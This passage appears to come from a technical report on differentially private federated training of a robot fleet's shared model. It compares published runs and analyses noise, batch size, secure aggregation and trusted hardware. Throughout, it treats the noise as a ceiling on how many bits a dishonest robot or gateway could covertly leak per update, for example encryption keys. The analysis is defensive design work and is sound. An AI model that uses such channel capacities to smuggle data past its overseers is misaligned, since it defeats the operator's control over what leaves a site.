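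They also tested which of a user's records to train on, comparing random records, the longest, the shortest, and those that the pretrained model predicted best or worst. With user-level sampling, they could also join a user's records into one document and draw random passages from it, which worked best on both datasets. With the example-level method, the longest emails worked best for Enron, while the choice hardly mattered for the books.

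Under the example-level method, more records per user added variety but also required more noise, so the best number depended on ε. For Enron, it was five records at ε = 1 and ten at ε = 8. Under user-level sampling, more records didn't require more noise and generally helped, with diminishing returns, although on Enron five records did slightly worse than two at every ε.

The difference was small when each method used its best settings. The table gives perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

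| Dataset | ε | Example-level method | User-level sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails | 1 | 33.50 | 33.36 |
| Enron emails | 8 | 28.51 | 28.32 |
| Book summaries | 1 | 27.41 | 27.29 |
| Book summaries | 8 | 27.00 | 27.02 |

Clipping and noise themselves raised perplexity by much more. Without either, user-level training on ten records per user reached a perplexity of 18.64 on Enron and 24.12 on the books. Larger batches generally improved both methods, and user-level sampling was less sensitive to the clip norm.

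Chua and colleagues also examined a method with better theoretical guarantees, which adds less noise when users' updates are close together. It would have helped only if the typical distance between updates were below about a tenth of the clip norm, but in their data the distance was about equal to the clip norm. Robots at different sites may have the same problem, since their recordings can differ as much as people's emails.

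Both groups calculated ε as if they had drawn users at random, but they went through the data in shuffled order, which can give weaker privacy. Charles and colleagues therefore advise against using such figures as guarantees for sensitive data. For CC-News, they also calculated ε as if there were ten times as many users as the dataset contained. These shortcuts affect ε but not the ceiling on leakage for a known participation.

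### The noise multipliers in published runs

The table below converts published noise multipliers into bits. The last column shows what a dishonest sender could leak if it took part in every round, as a robot in a small fleet might. Charles and colleagues don't list their multipliers, so the value for their run is estimated from the number of users, the cohort size, 10,000 rounds and the privacy budget.

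| Run | Privacy unit | Batch or cohort | ε | z | Bits per participation | Bits if present in every round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma, trained from scratch | one sequence of 1,024 tokens | about 518,000 | 2 | 0.61 | 1.9 | 191,000 over 100,000 rounds |
| Hou and colleagues, sampled clients | one client | 1,000 of 72,000 | 7 | 0.52 | 2.7 | 53 over 20 rounds |
| Hou and colleagues, sampled clients | one client | 1,000 of 72,000 | 1 | 1.14 | 0.56 | 11 over 20 rounds |
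| Hou and colleagues, all clients | one client | 72,000 | 7 | 3.35 | 0.064 | 1.3 over 20 rounds |
| Charles and colleagues, Stack Overflow | one user | 4,096 of 342,477 | 4 | about 1.9 | about 0.2 | about 2,000 over 10,000 rounds |

In the actual runs, sampling kept the totals much lower. VaultGemma's training drew each sequence about four times on average, which allows about 8 bits of leakage. The Stack Overflow run drew each user about 120 times, which allows about 24 bits.

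An operator who looks up other runs has to check how each paper defines its noise scale. For example, *How Does Muon Work in Private Deep Learning?* defines it on the average of the batch instead of the sum, so the operator has to multiply it by the batch size to get z. With a batch of 10,000, noise of 0.00005 times the clip norm on the average corresponds to z = 0.5.

The noise multipliers in successful training runs overlap with those a gateway would need. VaultGemma's is high enough for a ceiling of 3 bits per update but not for 1 bit, and the Stack Overflow run used more noise than either ceiling requires. A limit of a few bits per participation therefore doesn't by itself prevent a model from learning.

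However, a workable noise multiplier doesn't guarantee that training will succeed. In Hou and colleagues' method, a server's language model writes synthetic text, and each client sends back 18,000 scores for how closely the samples resemble its own text. Before training on this synthetic text, a small model predicted 60.6% of tokens correctly in biology abstracts. With all clients taking part, training on it raised accuracy to 68.6% at both ε = 7 and ε = 1, compared with 72.2% after ordinary training on the private data. Standard federated training, in which each client sent 82 million parameter changes, reached only 61.7% with the same multipliers. The privacy unit was also small, since each client held a single abstract or speech.

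All the runs in the table also add their noise to a sum of many contributions. In Hou and colleagues' method, each of 1,000 clients adds a thousandth of the noise variance, and a cryptographic protocol reveals only the total. At z = 0.52, each client can leak at most 2.7 bits through the total. If an outsider could read one client's scores before the protocol combined them, those scores could carry about 2,400 bits.

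If a gateway instead adds the full noise to every update, the noise in the sum grows with the square root of the number of contributions. At the same multiplier, it would be about 32 times as strong with 1,000 clients, 64 times with the Stack Overflow cohort and 720 times with VaultGemma's batch.

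## How much noise a model can learn through, and what larger batches buy

The noise multiplier z determines how many bits one robot can leak, but not whether the shared model improves. To judge that, the operator has to compare the noise left after averaging with the length of the averaged update.

### The noise-to-signal ratio

Suppose a trusted server adds up the clipped updates of n robots, adds Gaussian noise once to the sum, and shows outsiders only the result. This noise is about z × C × √d long, the same as noise on a single update. The server then divides by n to get the average, which divides the noise by n as well. An average of clipped updates is never longer than C, so dividing the length of the noise by C gives the noise-to-signal ratio:

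NSR = z × √d / n.

The limit on leakage determines z, and halving that limit multiplies both z and the NSR by 1.4. Quadrupling the number of exported parameters doubles the NSR, because every parameter gets noise while the clip norm stays the same. Increasing the number of robots tenfold cuts the NSR to a tenth. For the π0.5 adapter, with 0.12 billion values and z = 0.49 (3 bits per update), the NSR is 5.4 with 1,000 robots and 0.54 with 10,000. If each gateway adds full noise to its own update instead, the NSR falls only as 1/√n.

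The NSR is a best case because it assumes the average update has length C, which happens only if every robot sends a full-length update in the same direction. If the updates partly cancel and the average is only 0.2C long, the actual ratio of noise to signal is five times the NSR.

### Why training can survive a ratio above 1

At an NSR of 2.4, the noise is more than twice as long as the longest possible average update. Training can still work because the noise spreads over all d directions, while the useful part of the update lies in a few. In a model with 30 million parameters, noise of that length typically moves the model only about 0.0004C along any one direction. Each step therefore still moves the model in the useful directions, but also adds a large random movement spread across all the others.

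The sideways movements largely cancel over many rounds because the server draws fresh noise each time. Sander, Stock and Sablayrolles (2022) explain this with a one-parameter model in *TAN Without a Burn*. Over S steps, contributions that point the same way grow in proportion to S, while independent noise grows only with √S. At an NSR of 2.4, 100 rounds of full-length updates in a constant direction move the model 100C in that direction and about 24C in a random direction.

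The server can also average the noisy updates of recent rounds before it changes the model, a standard technique called momentum. If the running average keeps 90% of its old value each round and takes 10% from the new update, its noise shrinks to about 23% of the length of the noise in a single update. This doesn't raise the covert ceiling, because the server uses only values that already contain the noise.

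The length of the noise also overstates its effect on a neural network. Wang, Bu and Zhang (2026), in *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization*, point out that the update from one training example changes a layer's response to a single pattern of inputs, while Gaussian noise acts weakly on all patterns. In a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the noise must be about 16 times as long as such an update to affect any one pattern as strongly.

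Noise still slows learning, because the sideways movement tends to make the model worse. Smaller steps help, since halving the step halves the progress but cuts the damage to a quarter. In a simplified model where the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) curves equally in all directions, the best possible progress per round is 1/(1 + NSR²) of what it would be without noise. That is 80% at an NSR of 0.5, 50% at 1, 15% at 2.4 and 1% at 10. This formula has no sharp threshold, but as the model improves, the robots' updates become less similar and their average gets shorter. The noise stays the same length, so progress eventually stops.

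### The best batch size at a fixed privacy budget

In *How Does Muon Work in Private Deep Learning?* (October 2026), Gaponov, Malinovsky and colleagues measured which ratio works best. They trained two small networks from scratch at ε = 8. One, with about 2 million parameters, learned to classify photographs in 80 passes through the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. The other, with about 30 million parameters, learned to predict text in about one pass through 586,000 passages.

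For each batch size, they calculated the noise multiplier needed for ε = 8. They then searched for the best learning rate and momentum for several optimizers, the rules that turn an averaged update into a change in the model. Since the amount of data was fixed, a larger batch meant fewer steps. The tables show their results, with the ceiling of 0.72/z² bits added.

| Images: batch | Steps | z | Bits per participation | NSR |
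|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 62,500 | 0.58 | 2.1 | 12.9 |
| 128 | 31,250 | 0.65 | 1.7 | 7.2 |
| 256 | 15,625 | 0.74 | 1.3 | 4.1 |
| 512 | 7,812 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 2.4 |
| 1,024 | 3,906 | 1.07 | 0.63 | 1.5 |
| 5,000 (among the best) | 800 | 1.98 | 0.18 | 0.56 |
| 10,000 (among the best) | 400 | 2.70 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| 25,000 | 160 | 4.14 | 0.04 | 0.23 |

| Text: batch | Steps | z | Bits per participation | NSR | Best loss with privacy | Best loss without privacy |
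|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 4,578 | 0.40 | 4.5 | 17.0 | 6.78 | 3.86 |
| 256 | 2,289 | 0.42 | 4.1 | 8.9 | 6.67 | 3.91 |
| 512 | 1,144 | 0.43 | 3.9 | 4.7 | 6.49 | 3.97 |
| 1,024 | 572 | 0.46 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 6.33 | 4.10 |
| 2,048 | 286 | 0.48 | 3.1 | 1.3 | 6.36 | – |
| 4,096 | 143 | 0.52 | 2.7 | 0.69 | 6.51 | – |
| 8,192 | 72 | 0.55 | 2.4 | 0.37 | 6.61 | – |
| 16,384 | 36 | 0.60 | 2.0 | 0.20 | 6.79 | – |

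The best batch sizes with privacy were 15 to 300 times larger than those without. For text, they rose from 32–64 to between 1,024 and 4,096, depending on the optimizer. For images, they rose from 256 or less to between 5,000 and 10,000. The NSR at these larger batch sizes was 0.4 to 0.6 for images and 0.7 to 2.4 for text.

The smallest and largest batches both did badly on text. With a batch of 128, the model took 4,578 steps, but the noise was 17 times as long as the clip norm. With a batch of 16,384, there was little noise but only 36 steps. If each step is worth 1/(1 + NSR²) of a noise-free step, these runs were worth about 16 and 35 noise-free steps, compared with 106 for a batch of 2,048, so the formula is roughly right about the best batch size. For images, it predicts a best batch size near 1,000, which is too small, perhaps because after 80 passes through the data, noise holds the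 model back more than a lack of steps does.

No proof explains these optima. Gaponov and colleagues prove that their training method converges, but at typical momentum settings the proof requires an NSR 4 to 27 times lower than the values that worked best. The ranges are therefore observations from two small networks and may differ for other models.

Even the best batch size under a fixed privacy budget can give a poor model. The lowest private loss for text was 6.33, while the same network reached 3.86 without privacy. The private model's perplexity was therefore 560, equivalent to choosing among 560 equally likely tokens, compared with 47 without privacy. Changing the batch size from 128 to the best value lowered the private loss by 0.45, which left a gap of almost 2.5. A fleet that reaches an NSR of 2.4 can therefore expect some learning, but not necessarily a useful model.

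At the best batch sizes for text, z ranged from 0.46 to 0.52, close to the 0.49 that a gateway needs for a ceiling of 3 bits.

A growing fleet would benefit more from each increase in n than the image runs did from larger batches. In those runs, each larger batch contained a bigger share of all the photographs, so secret sampling gave less protection and z had to rise. As a result, a batch 390 times as large lowered the NSR only by a factor of 56. If an operator sets z by a limit in bits per update, z stays the same as the fleet grows, and ten times as many robots cut the NSR to a tenth.

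### Predicting the loss from the noise

The two networks were small and were trained on little data. In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters to fill in missing words, and worked out how the best settings change with model size, data and computing power.

Their main quantity is the noise-batch ratio, z divided by the batch size. With a clip norm of 1, this is the standard deviation of the noise on each value of the average, and multiplying it by √d gives the NSR. They tested 18 noise levels and recorded the loss over up to 128,000 steps. They used these measurements to build a function that predicts the loss from the model's size, the number of steps and the noise-batch ratio.

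Gaponov and colleagues simulated enormous batches instead of training with them. They used 1,024 examples per step in every main run and added only as much noise as a larger batch would have left in the average. This method assumes that the privacy noise far outweighs the random variation from choosing examples, and they found that it was at least 26 times as large in all their runs.

The shortcut isn't perfect. When McKenna and colleagues kept the noise-batch ratio at about 0.00003 and changed only the actual batch size, a small model reached a loss of 3.59 with 128 examples per step and 4.06 with 8,192. They had expected larger batches to do at least as well and could not explain the result. Sander and colleagues saw a similar effect on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and suggested that the natural randomness of small batches helps training. Batches of 2,048 and 8,192 gave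 similar results, so the predictions should still be roughly right for large batches.

The function shows how to divide a given amount of computation among model size, batch size and steps. The best division used 5 to 100 times less computation than common choices for about the same loss and privacy. It usually combined a much smaller model with a much larger batch. With 10²² arithmetic operations, the best private model had about 100 million parameters, compared with about 10 billion without privacy. Even at ε = 1,000, which offers practically no formal protection, the best ratio of training text to model size was closer to the ratio at ε = 1 than to that of ordinary training.

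More computation helps only up to a point that depends mainly on how many people contribute data. The table shows the predicted loss at ε = 4 once extra computation no longer helps.

| Contributors | Lowest predicted loss | Model parameters | Batch | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 6.65 | 4.6 million | 4,100 | 1,800 |
| 1 million | 4.62 | 19 million | 23,000 | 6,500 |
| 10 million | 2.81 | 49 million | 220,000 | 11,000 |
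| 100 million | 1.66 | 330 million | 880,000 | 49,000 |
| 1 billion | 1.23 | 330 million | 880,000 | 110,000 |

McKenna and colleagues say their method fits best when each contributor is a user with an endless supply of fresh data, which a working robot also has. By these figures, a language model trained from scratch by a fleet of 100,000 robots would learn very little, however much computing power the fleet had. The predictions don't cover fine-tuning, where the model already has most of its skills.

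### VaultGemma

Google used an improved version of these scaling laws to plan VaultGemma. With a billion parameters, a batch of about 518,000 sequences and a noise multiplier of 0.61, the run had an NSR of about 0.04, at most a tenth of the NSR at the best batch sizes in Gaponov and colleagues' experiments. To make such large batches practical, the team limited each sequence to 1,024 tokens and trained on 2,048 of Google's AI chips. The final loss was within 1% of the prediction.

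*VaultGemma* compares the result with Gemma 3, an ordinary Google model of the same size, and with GPT-2, a somewhat larger model from 2019.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Choosing how a text continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

Google concludes that private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from roughly five years earlier. The gap between private and ordinary models is largest for trivia. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reports that VaultGemma, which was trained privately, gets a larger share of its facts wrong than any ordinary Gemma model in the comparison. On average, 43% of the facts in its answers were correct.

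This weakness follows from the protection. According to Google's announcement of *VaultGemma*, the model essentially doesn't learn a fact that appears in only one training sequence, but can generally learn one that appears in many. In a robot fleet, the shared model could likewise learn how to grip a box that thousands of robots handle, but not much about a fault that only one robot encountered. A ceiling of 3 bits per update prevents any single robot from passing on a detailed lesson, even a legitimate one.

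A fleet would need about 518,000 robots in every round to match VaultGemma's batch. It could reach the same NSR with fewer robots if it exported fewer parameters.

### More experience per update or more robots per round

For a robot fleet, a "larger batch" can mean more recordings used for each update or more robots in each round. Only adding robots reduces the noise, and neither change affects a robot's ceiling.

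More local experience helps because it makes more of the clipped update useful. Suppose the change that a robot computes from one recording has a useful part of length 1 and a random part of length 10. If the gateway clips this change to length C, the useful part is only 0.1C long. If the robot first averages over 100 independent recordings, the random part shrinks to length 1, and the useful part of the clipped update grows to 0.71C. This has about the same effect on learning as seven times as many robots. With 10,000 recordings, the useful part reaches 0.995C, only 1.4 times as long as with 100. After that, only more robots, fewer parameters or a weaker limit on leakage can much improve the ratio of useful signal to added noise.

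More local experience also reduces a distortion that clipping causes. Gaponov and colleagues give an example with one parameter, a clip norm of 1 and three updates of +4, −1 and −1. The true average is +0.67, but clipping turns the +4 into +1, and the average becomes −0.33. The model then moves the wrong way, and adding robots with the same mix of updates wouldn't change that. In their analysis, the distortion depends on how much the updates differ. As long as this spread is smaller than the clip norm, halving it cuts the bound on the distortion to a quarter. Averaging over four times as many independent recordings halves the random part of the spread.

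Recordings from one robot aren't fully independent, however. If its arm has a calibration error, every recording contains the same error, and averaging the recordings doesn't remove it. The server can cancel such errors only by combining updates from robots at different sites.

More data can also help when the noise stays the same. Sander and colleagues trained an image classifier on different amounts of data, keeping the batch size, noise multiplier and number of steps fixed. Its accuracy rose from 59.9% with 5,000 photographs to 74.0% with 50,000. They clipped each photograph's contribution separately, so the gain reflects more varied data rather than averaging within one update.

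### Exporting weekly instead of daily

A robot can collect more experience per update by exporting less often. At z = 0.49, each update can leak at most 3 bits, whether it contains a day's experience or a week's. Daily exports can therefore leak up to 1,095 bits a year, enough for eight 128-bit encryption keys, while weekly exports can leak up to 156 bits, enough for one.

This sevenfold cut also slows learning. With a seventh of the rounds and the same noise in each, the useful movement falls by a factor of 7, while the accumulated noise falls only by √7, or about 2.6. The ratio of useful movement to noise therefore falls by a factor of 2.6 if every update is equally informative. But a week's update should be more informative than a day's. In the example above, a robot with 10 recordings a day would raise the useful part of its update from 0.30C to 0.64C by waiting a week, which makes up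 for most of the loss. With 100 recordings a day, the useful part would rise only from 0.71C to 0.94C.

The operator could instead keep the yearly total at 156 bits and choose between many noisy rounds and a few cleaner ones. Daily exports would need z = 1.3, while weekly exports need only 0.49. Over a whole run of T rounds, the useful movement is at most √T/NSR times as long as the accumulated noise, and

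T/NSR² = (total bits per robot / 0.72) × n²/d.

The right-hand side doesn't depend on the number of rounds, so for a given fleet and number of exported parameters, the total number of bits each robot may leak determines how far the useful movement can exceed the noise. With 10,000 robots, the π0.5 adapter and 156 bits per robot, the useful movement is at most 13 times as long as the noise. By the same calculation, the ratio was 10 for the best text run in Gaponov and colleagues' study and more than 8,000 for VaultGemma.

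Using fewer, less noisy steps can still improve accuracy, as long as the model has enough steps to learn. Sander and colleagues tested this trade-off on ImageNet by varying the number of steps while keeping the total noise relative to the signal constant. In small-scale simulations, cutting the number of steps from 72,000 to 18,000 raised accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, but cutting it to 9,000 lowered accuracy by 6.2 points. Increasing it to 288,000 lowered accuracy by 1.9 points. In full-scale training at ε = 8, the cut to 18,000 steps raised accuracy from 36.1% to 39.2%.

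Steps and batch size are not interchangeable in ordinary training either. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) proposes a scaling law for language models with separate terms for the two, and the law correctly predicts how the best batch size grows. One update from a week of experience is therefore not simply equivalent to seven daily updates.

A fleet has time for few training steps, because each one takes a day or a week. The best text run above used 572 steps, which would take 1.6 years with daily exports and 11 years with weekly ones. VaultGemma's 100,000 steps would take 274 years even at one a day. Weekly exports are realistic only if the model needs no more than a few dozen steps, which usually means it must already perform well at the start.

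Exporting less often also leaves robots with an older shared model. Just before a weekly update, the model lacks the fleet's experience from the past seven days, compared with one day under daily exports. If a new type of package arrives on Monday and the robots export on Sunday night, they work all week without one another's experience of it. Each robot could use its own locally trained copy in the meantime, but the copies diverge as they adapt to their own sites, and their updates may differ more when the server averages them.

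Waiting longer between exports does less harm when each robot can learn more alone. *Statistical Limits and Efficient Algorithms for Differentially Private Federated Learning* (2026) finds that participants with plenty of data can communicate less often without losing much accuracy, because their local models are fairly accurate. This advantage disappears when there are many participants with little data each. In that study, participants add noise at every local training step, whereas a gateway adds it only once per export.

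## Fleet size and the place where noise is added

Adding robots to each round reduces the noise in the average update. The rate of reduction depends on whether one machine adds noise to the combined update or each gateway adds noise to its own robot's update.

### One draw of noise or one per robot

For n robots that export d parameters each, with noise on the sum, the previous section gave

NSR = z × √d / n.

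With per-robot noise, each gateway adds noise with a standard deviation of zC before the update leaves the site. The sum then contains n independent draws. Their variances add up, so the noise on each value of the sum has a standard deviation of √n × zC. Dividing by n leaves zC/√n, so

NSR = z × √(d/n).

Both arrangements give each robot the same ceiling of 0.72/z² bits per round, but with n robots, per-robot noise makes the average √n times as noisy. That is 10 times for 100 robots and 100 times for 10,000. Rangwala and colleagues describe this factor as the tradeoff for not relying on the aggregator to add the noise.

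At an NSR of 1, a fleet needs a cohort of z√d robots if noise is added to the sum, or z²d robots if it is added to each robot's update. The table uses z = 0.5, which allows up to 2.9 bits to leak per update.

| Exported parameters | Robots per round, noise on the sum | Robots per round, per-robot noise |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 50 | 2,500 |
| 1 million | 500 | 250,000 |
| 10 million | 1,600 | 2.5 million |
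| 120 million (π0.5 adapter) | 5,500 | 30 million |
| 1 billion | 16,000 | 250 million |
| 3.62 billion (full π0.5) | 30,000 | 900 million |

Each number in the last column is the square of the one beside it, apart from rounding, so tightening a requirement increases the number of robots needed by a larger factor with per-robot noise. Halving the NSR takes twice as many robots with noise on the sum and four times as many with per-robot noise. Lowering the ceiling from 2.9 bits to 1 bit takes 1.7 times as many with noise on the sum and 2.9 times as many with per-robot noise.

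### Why more rounds do not help

For a given final ratio of noise to useful movement, the number of rounds doesn't change how much each robot could leak. The previous section showed this for noise added to the sum, and it also holds for per-robot noise, so a small fleet can't make up for its size by training for more rounds.

Over T rounds, the noise shrinks by a factor of √T relative to the useful movement, so the ratio at the end of the run is at best

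final NSR = z × √(d/(n × T)).

A robot that exports in every round can leak 0.72 × T/z² bits in total. Solving the formula above for T/z² and putting it in gives

total per robot = 0.72 × d / (n × final NSR²) bits.

The expression no longer contains the number of rounds or the noise multiplier. For example, suppose 1,000 robots each export 10 million parameters and the operator accepts a final NSR of 1.

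| Rounds | Noise multiplier z | Bits per round | Bits over the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 7,200 | 7,200 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 72 | 7,200 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.72 | 7,200 |

More rounds allow more noise in each one but also give the robot more chances to send, and the two effects cancel exactly. A final NSR of 1 also allows a lot of noise, because the model has then moved as far in random directions as in the useful one. In the best text run from the previous section, the useful movement was at most 10 times as long as the noise. Matching that ratio would raise the total to 720,000 bits per robot.

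Multiplying the formula by n gives a fleet-wide total of 0.72 × d/NSR² bits, regardless of fleet size. At a final NSR of 1, the robots necessarily have a combined capacity of 0.72 bits per exported parameter, and a larger fleet only reduces each robot's share.

With noise on the sum, the same steps give 0.72 × d/(n² × NSR²) bits per robot, or 7.2 bits for the fleet in the table. To keep each robot below 128 bits with the π0.5 adapter and a final NSR of 1, an operator needs about 820 robots with noise on the sum or about 675,000 with per-robot noise.

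### Attempts to make per-device noise practical

Privacy researchers call per-robot noise local differential privacy, in which each participant protects its own data before anyone else sees it. *Protection Against Reconstruction and Its Applications in Private Federated Learning* (Bhowmick, Duchi and colleagues, 2018) describes an attempt at Apple to make it work for neural networks. The paper explains that a local guarantee of ε limits a participant to communicating about ε bits, so learning needs roughly d/ε times as much data. It also cites a proof by Duchi and Rogers that, in the worst case, neither a better noise design nor a looser definition of differential privacy avoids this increase. The choice of Gaussian noise is therefore not the reason the cohorts in the table above are so large.

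They therefore accepted very large values of ε, from 50 to 10,000. Their method splits an update into a direction and a length. The device usually sends a random direction from the region around the true one, and otherwise one from outside that region. It rounds the length to a point on a grid and sometimes replaces that point with another chosen at random.

The experiments included image classifiers trained from scratch and two adapted pretrained models, one for images and one for predicting words. The networks had between 1.1 and 13.4 million trainable parameters, and each round combined updates from 75 to 200 simulated devices. With large ε, accuracy was close to that of training without noise, but smaller values could reduce it substantially. In a simpler simulation with 500 parameters and 100,000 examples, the model did no better than random guessing unless ε was at least an eighth of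 the number of parameters, or about 62.

These settings allow a lot of leakage. At ε = 500, one update can carry up to 721 bits, and for the word predictor, ε went up to 10,000, which allows 14,400 bits per update. For the 3.3-million-parameter network that learned to read handwritten digits, the method's output at ε = 500 is about 58 times as long as the update's direction vector. Gaussian noise of that length has a multiplier of 0.032 and a ceiling of about 700 bits, so the method can leak about as much as ordinary noise at the same accuracy.

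Bhowmick and colleagues considered this acceptable because they wanted to stop curious onlookers, such as company employees, from reconstructing a user's data. An onlooker who knows little about a photograph can't rebuild it from a few hundred bits. But a dishonest robot could use 700 bits to send five encryption keys in a single update. To protect users against outsiders, Bhowmick and colleagues added a second layer of noise to the combined update.

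*sqSGD* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) continued this line of work with a method that rounds each exported value to one of a few levels, randomizes the result and exports only part of each update. This improved training at the same privacy budget, but it too relies on large ε. For small ε, the paper gives a lower bound on the squared error that grows with d/(ε² × N), where N is the number of participants' contributions. A model with millions of parameters often has no more contributions than parameters, so the error stays too large for most such models to learn.

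### Noise on the sum without trusting the receiver

An isolated site can avoid adding noise to each robot's update if outsiders are guaranteed to see only a noised sum of the updates. Several arrangements can guarantee this, and they differ in whom the site has to trust.

**A combining machine inside the site.** If many robots work at one site, a machine behind the site's gateway can clip each robot's update, add the clipped updates together and add noise once to the sum. The operator must trust this machine to clip every update separately, keep the individual updates inside the site and generate noise that no robot can predict. The operator already relies on the gateway for the same things, so this requires little additional trust.

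The benefit of a larger fleet depends on how many robots share a site. Suppose 10,000 robots export the π0.5 adapter with z = 0.5. If all of them share one combining machine, the NSR is 0.55. If they work at 100 sites with 100 robots each, every site has to add full noise to its own sum, and the NSR is 5.5. If every robot works alone, the NSR is 55. In general, with s sites of m robots each, the NSR is z × √d/(m × √s), so doubling the robots at every site lowers the NSR more than doubling the number of sites.

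**Secure aggregation** is a cryptographic protocol that lets a receiver compute the sum of many updates without seeing any of them. In a common version, every pair of gateways agrees on a secret list of random numbers. One gateway adds the list to its update and the other subtracts it from its own. Each masked update looks random on its own, but the masks cancel in the sum.

Each gateway also adds a share of the noise, with a standard deviation of zC/√n, so no single machine holds the sum without noise. The n shares add up to noise with a standard deviation of zC, so the NSR is again z√d/n.

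The masks work on whole numbers, so the gateways must round the updates, and rounding can make an update longer than the clip norm. Xu and colleagues multiply each update by a large factor before rounding and include the possible extra length in their privacy calculation. The extra length matters more for larger exports. If a gateway rounds the π0.5 adapter in steps of C/10,000, the squared length and the covert ceiling can both grow by about 30%. Steps of C/100,000 reduce this growth to 0.3%.

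Zhang, Ramage and colleagues (2023), in *Private Federated Learning in Gboard*, explain that secure aggregation protects individual updates only if the server and enough of the participants follow the protocol and exchange keys correctly. An isolated site must therefore trust gateways that belong to other sites. If half of them secretly pass their updates and noise to the receiver, it can subtract both, which halves the variance of the remaining noise and doubles the ceiling. If the receiver controls all the other gateways, or has invented them, a site in a cohort of 1,000 has only its own share of the noise left. At z = 0.5, its ceiling rises from 2.9 bits to about 2,900.

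If a site trusts only t of the n gateways, including its own, each trusted gateway should add noise with a standard deviation of zC/√t. If all n gateways do so, the NSR rises by a factor of √(n/t). For example, the noise doubles if the site trusts 2,500 of 10,000 gateways. If the site trusts only its own gateway, t = 1 and the noise returns to the per-robot level.

Some processors, known as trusted hardware, can run a program in a protected area that even the machine's owner can't read, and can sign a statement that identifies the program. Each gateway checks the statement and then encrypts its update so that only this program can open it. The program sums the updates, adds noise once to the total and releases the result. Zhang, Ramage and colleagues described this approach in 2023 as a future way to let outsiders verify Google's privacy claims.

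The site then has to trust the chip's maker and the published program, and trust that there are no side channels, such as timing differences that reveal what the program is doing. If the protection fails, an attacker could read complete updates without noise. The gateways can limit the damage by also adding noise shares of zC/√n. This makes the noise in the sum 1.4 times as strong, but with z = 0.5 and 1,000 robots, a break-in would then expose at most 2,900 bits per update instead of billions.

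### Missing robots and small cohorts

Robots break down often enough to affect these protocols. In the 96-robot run in *Learning from Fleet Experience*, a local fault occurred every 22 minutes on average. Faults took up 1.3% of total robot time, so about one robot was out of action at any moment.

When a trusted machine adds the noise once, missing robots don't raise the ceiling. The noise stays the same and the sum contains fewer updates, so only learning suffers. When every gateway adds a share of the noise, each missing gateway's share is lost. If 30% are missing, the noise variance falls to 70% of the planned value, and the ceiling at z = 0.5 rises from 2.9 to 4.1 bits.

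The operator can prevent this by setting a minimum number of participants and sizing each gateway's share of the noise for that number. If at least 700 gateways in a cohort of 1,000 must report, each adds noise with a standard deviation of zC/√700. When all 1,000 report, the standard deviation of the total noise is about 20% higher than necessary. When fewer than 700 report, the protocol must not reveal the sum.

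If a gateway drops out after agreeing on masks, its masks no longer cancel and the sum becomes useless. The remaining gateways need a way to reconstruct the missing masks, but this recovery step must not let a dishonest receiver declare a working gateway missing and use the recovered masks to read its update.

A broken robot doesn't have to trigger any of this, because its gateway can stay in the round and send an update of zero plus the usual noise share. The protocol then depends on the gateways staying online, which is easier to ensure than keeping every robot running.

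Small cohorts are dangerous when sites size their noise for a larger group. In one consortium that Rangwala and colleagues analyze, sites report through national coordinators, with 30, 10, 5, 3, 1 and 1 sites per country. Suppose every site adds a noise share sized for a group of 30, and an outsider sees each country's total. A site that is alone in its country then has one thirtieth of the intended noise variance. At z = 0.5, its leakage ceiling is 86 bits instead of 2.9.

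### Google's keyboard

Adding noise to the sum of model updates works in a deployed product, Google's phone keyboard Gboard. *A Hassle-free Algorithm for Private Learning in Practice* (McMahan, Xu and Zhang, 2024) describes language models with about 6.4 million parameters that help the keyboard interpret what people type. Google trains them first on public web text and then on phones, usually with about 6,500 phones per round. Each language has between about 0.8 million and 17 million phones available.

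The table shows results for their newest noise method. Multiplying ρ by 1.44 gives the most that one phone could leak over the whole run.

| Language | Phones per round | Rounds | Most rounds any phone joined | ρ | Bits per phone over the run | Next words predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese (Brazil) | 12,000 | 2,000 | 2 | 0.014 | 0.02 | 13.96% |
| Portuguese (Brazil) | 6,500 | 2,000 | 1 | 0.022 | 0.03 | 13.86% |
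| Spanish (Spain) | 6,500 | 1,280 | 4 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 13.98% |
| Indonesian | 6,500 | about 2,350 | 5 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 5.87% |
| Portuguese (Portugal) | 6,000 | 320 | 6 | 0.75 | 1.1 | 13.66% |
| Portuguese (Portugal) | 3,000 | 430 | 4 | 1.11 | 1.6 | 13.76% |

The models that Google released to users had ρ between 0.022 and 1.39, or 0.03 to 2.0 bits per phone. The model for Spanish in Mexico had the highest ρ, and so the weakest privacy guarantee. By May 2025, Google had replaced all its keyboard language models that had been trained with federated learning but without differential privacy.

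The noise had little visible effect on how well the models worked for users. In live tests against models trained with Google's earlier noise methods, the share of words that users corrected changed by less than 0.4%, and typing speed by less than 0.25%. Xu and colleagues had earlier found that, in US English, Indian English and Brazilian Portuguese, users picked suggested words from private models between 0.39% less often and 0.19% more often than from neural networks trained without noise. In five European markets, where the private networks replaced a simpler kind of model, users picked suggestions 3% to 8% more often.

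The two Brazilian runs also test whether a larger cohort can support more noise. Google raised the cohort from 6,500 to 12,000 phones and the noise multiplier in the same proportion, from 8.7 to 16.1. Accuracy stayed about the same and ρ fell by more than a third. ρ would have fallen further if each phone had still joined only once, but a larger cohort uses up the available phones faster, so some joined more than once.

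Such rare participation largely explains why the totals are so low. A timer on each phone makes it wait, often for days, before it can join again. A dishonest phone could ignore the timer, and the published guarantee covers only phones that follow the rules. For robots, the gateway would have to enforce the waiting time. A fleet of a few thousand may also need every robot in every round. With fresh noise at z = 4.5, one participation leaks at most 0.04 bits, but 2,000 participations leak up to 71 bits.

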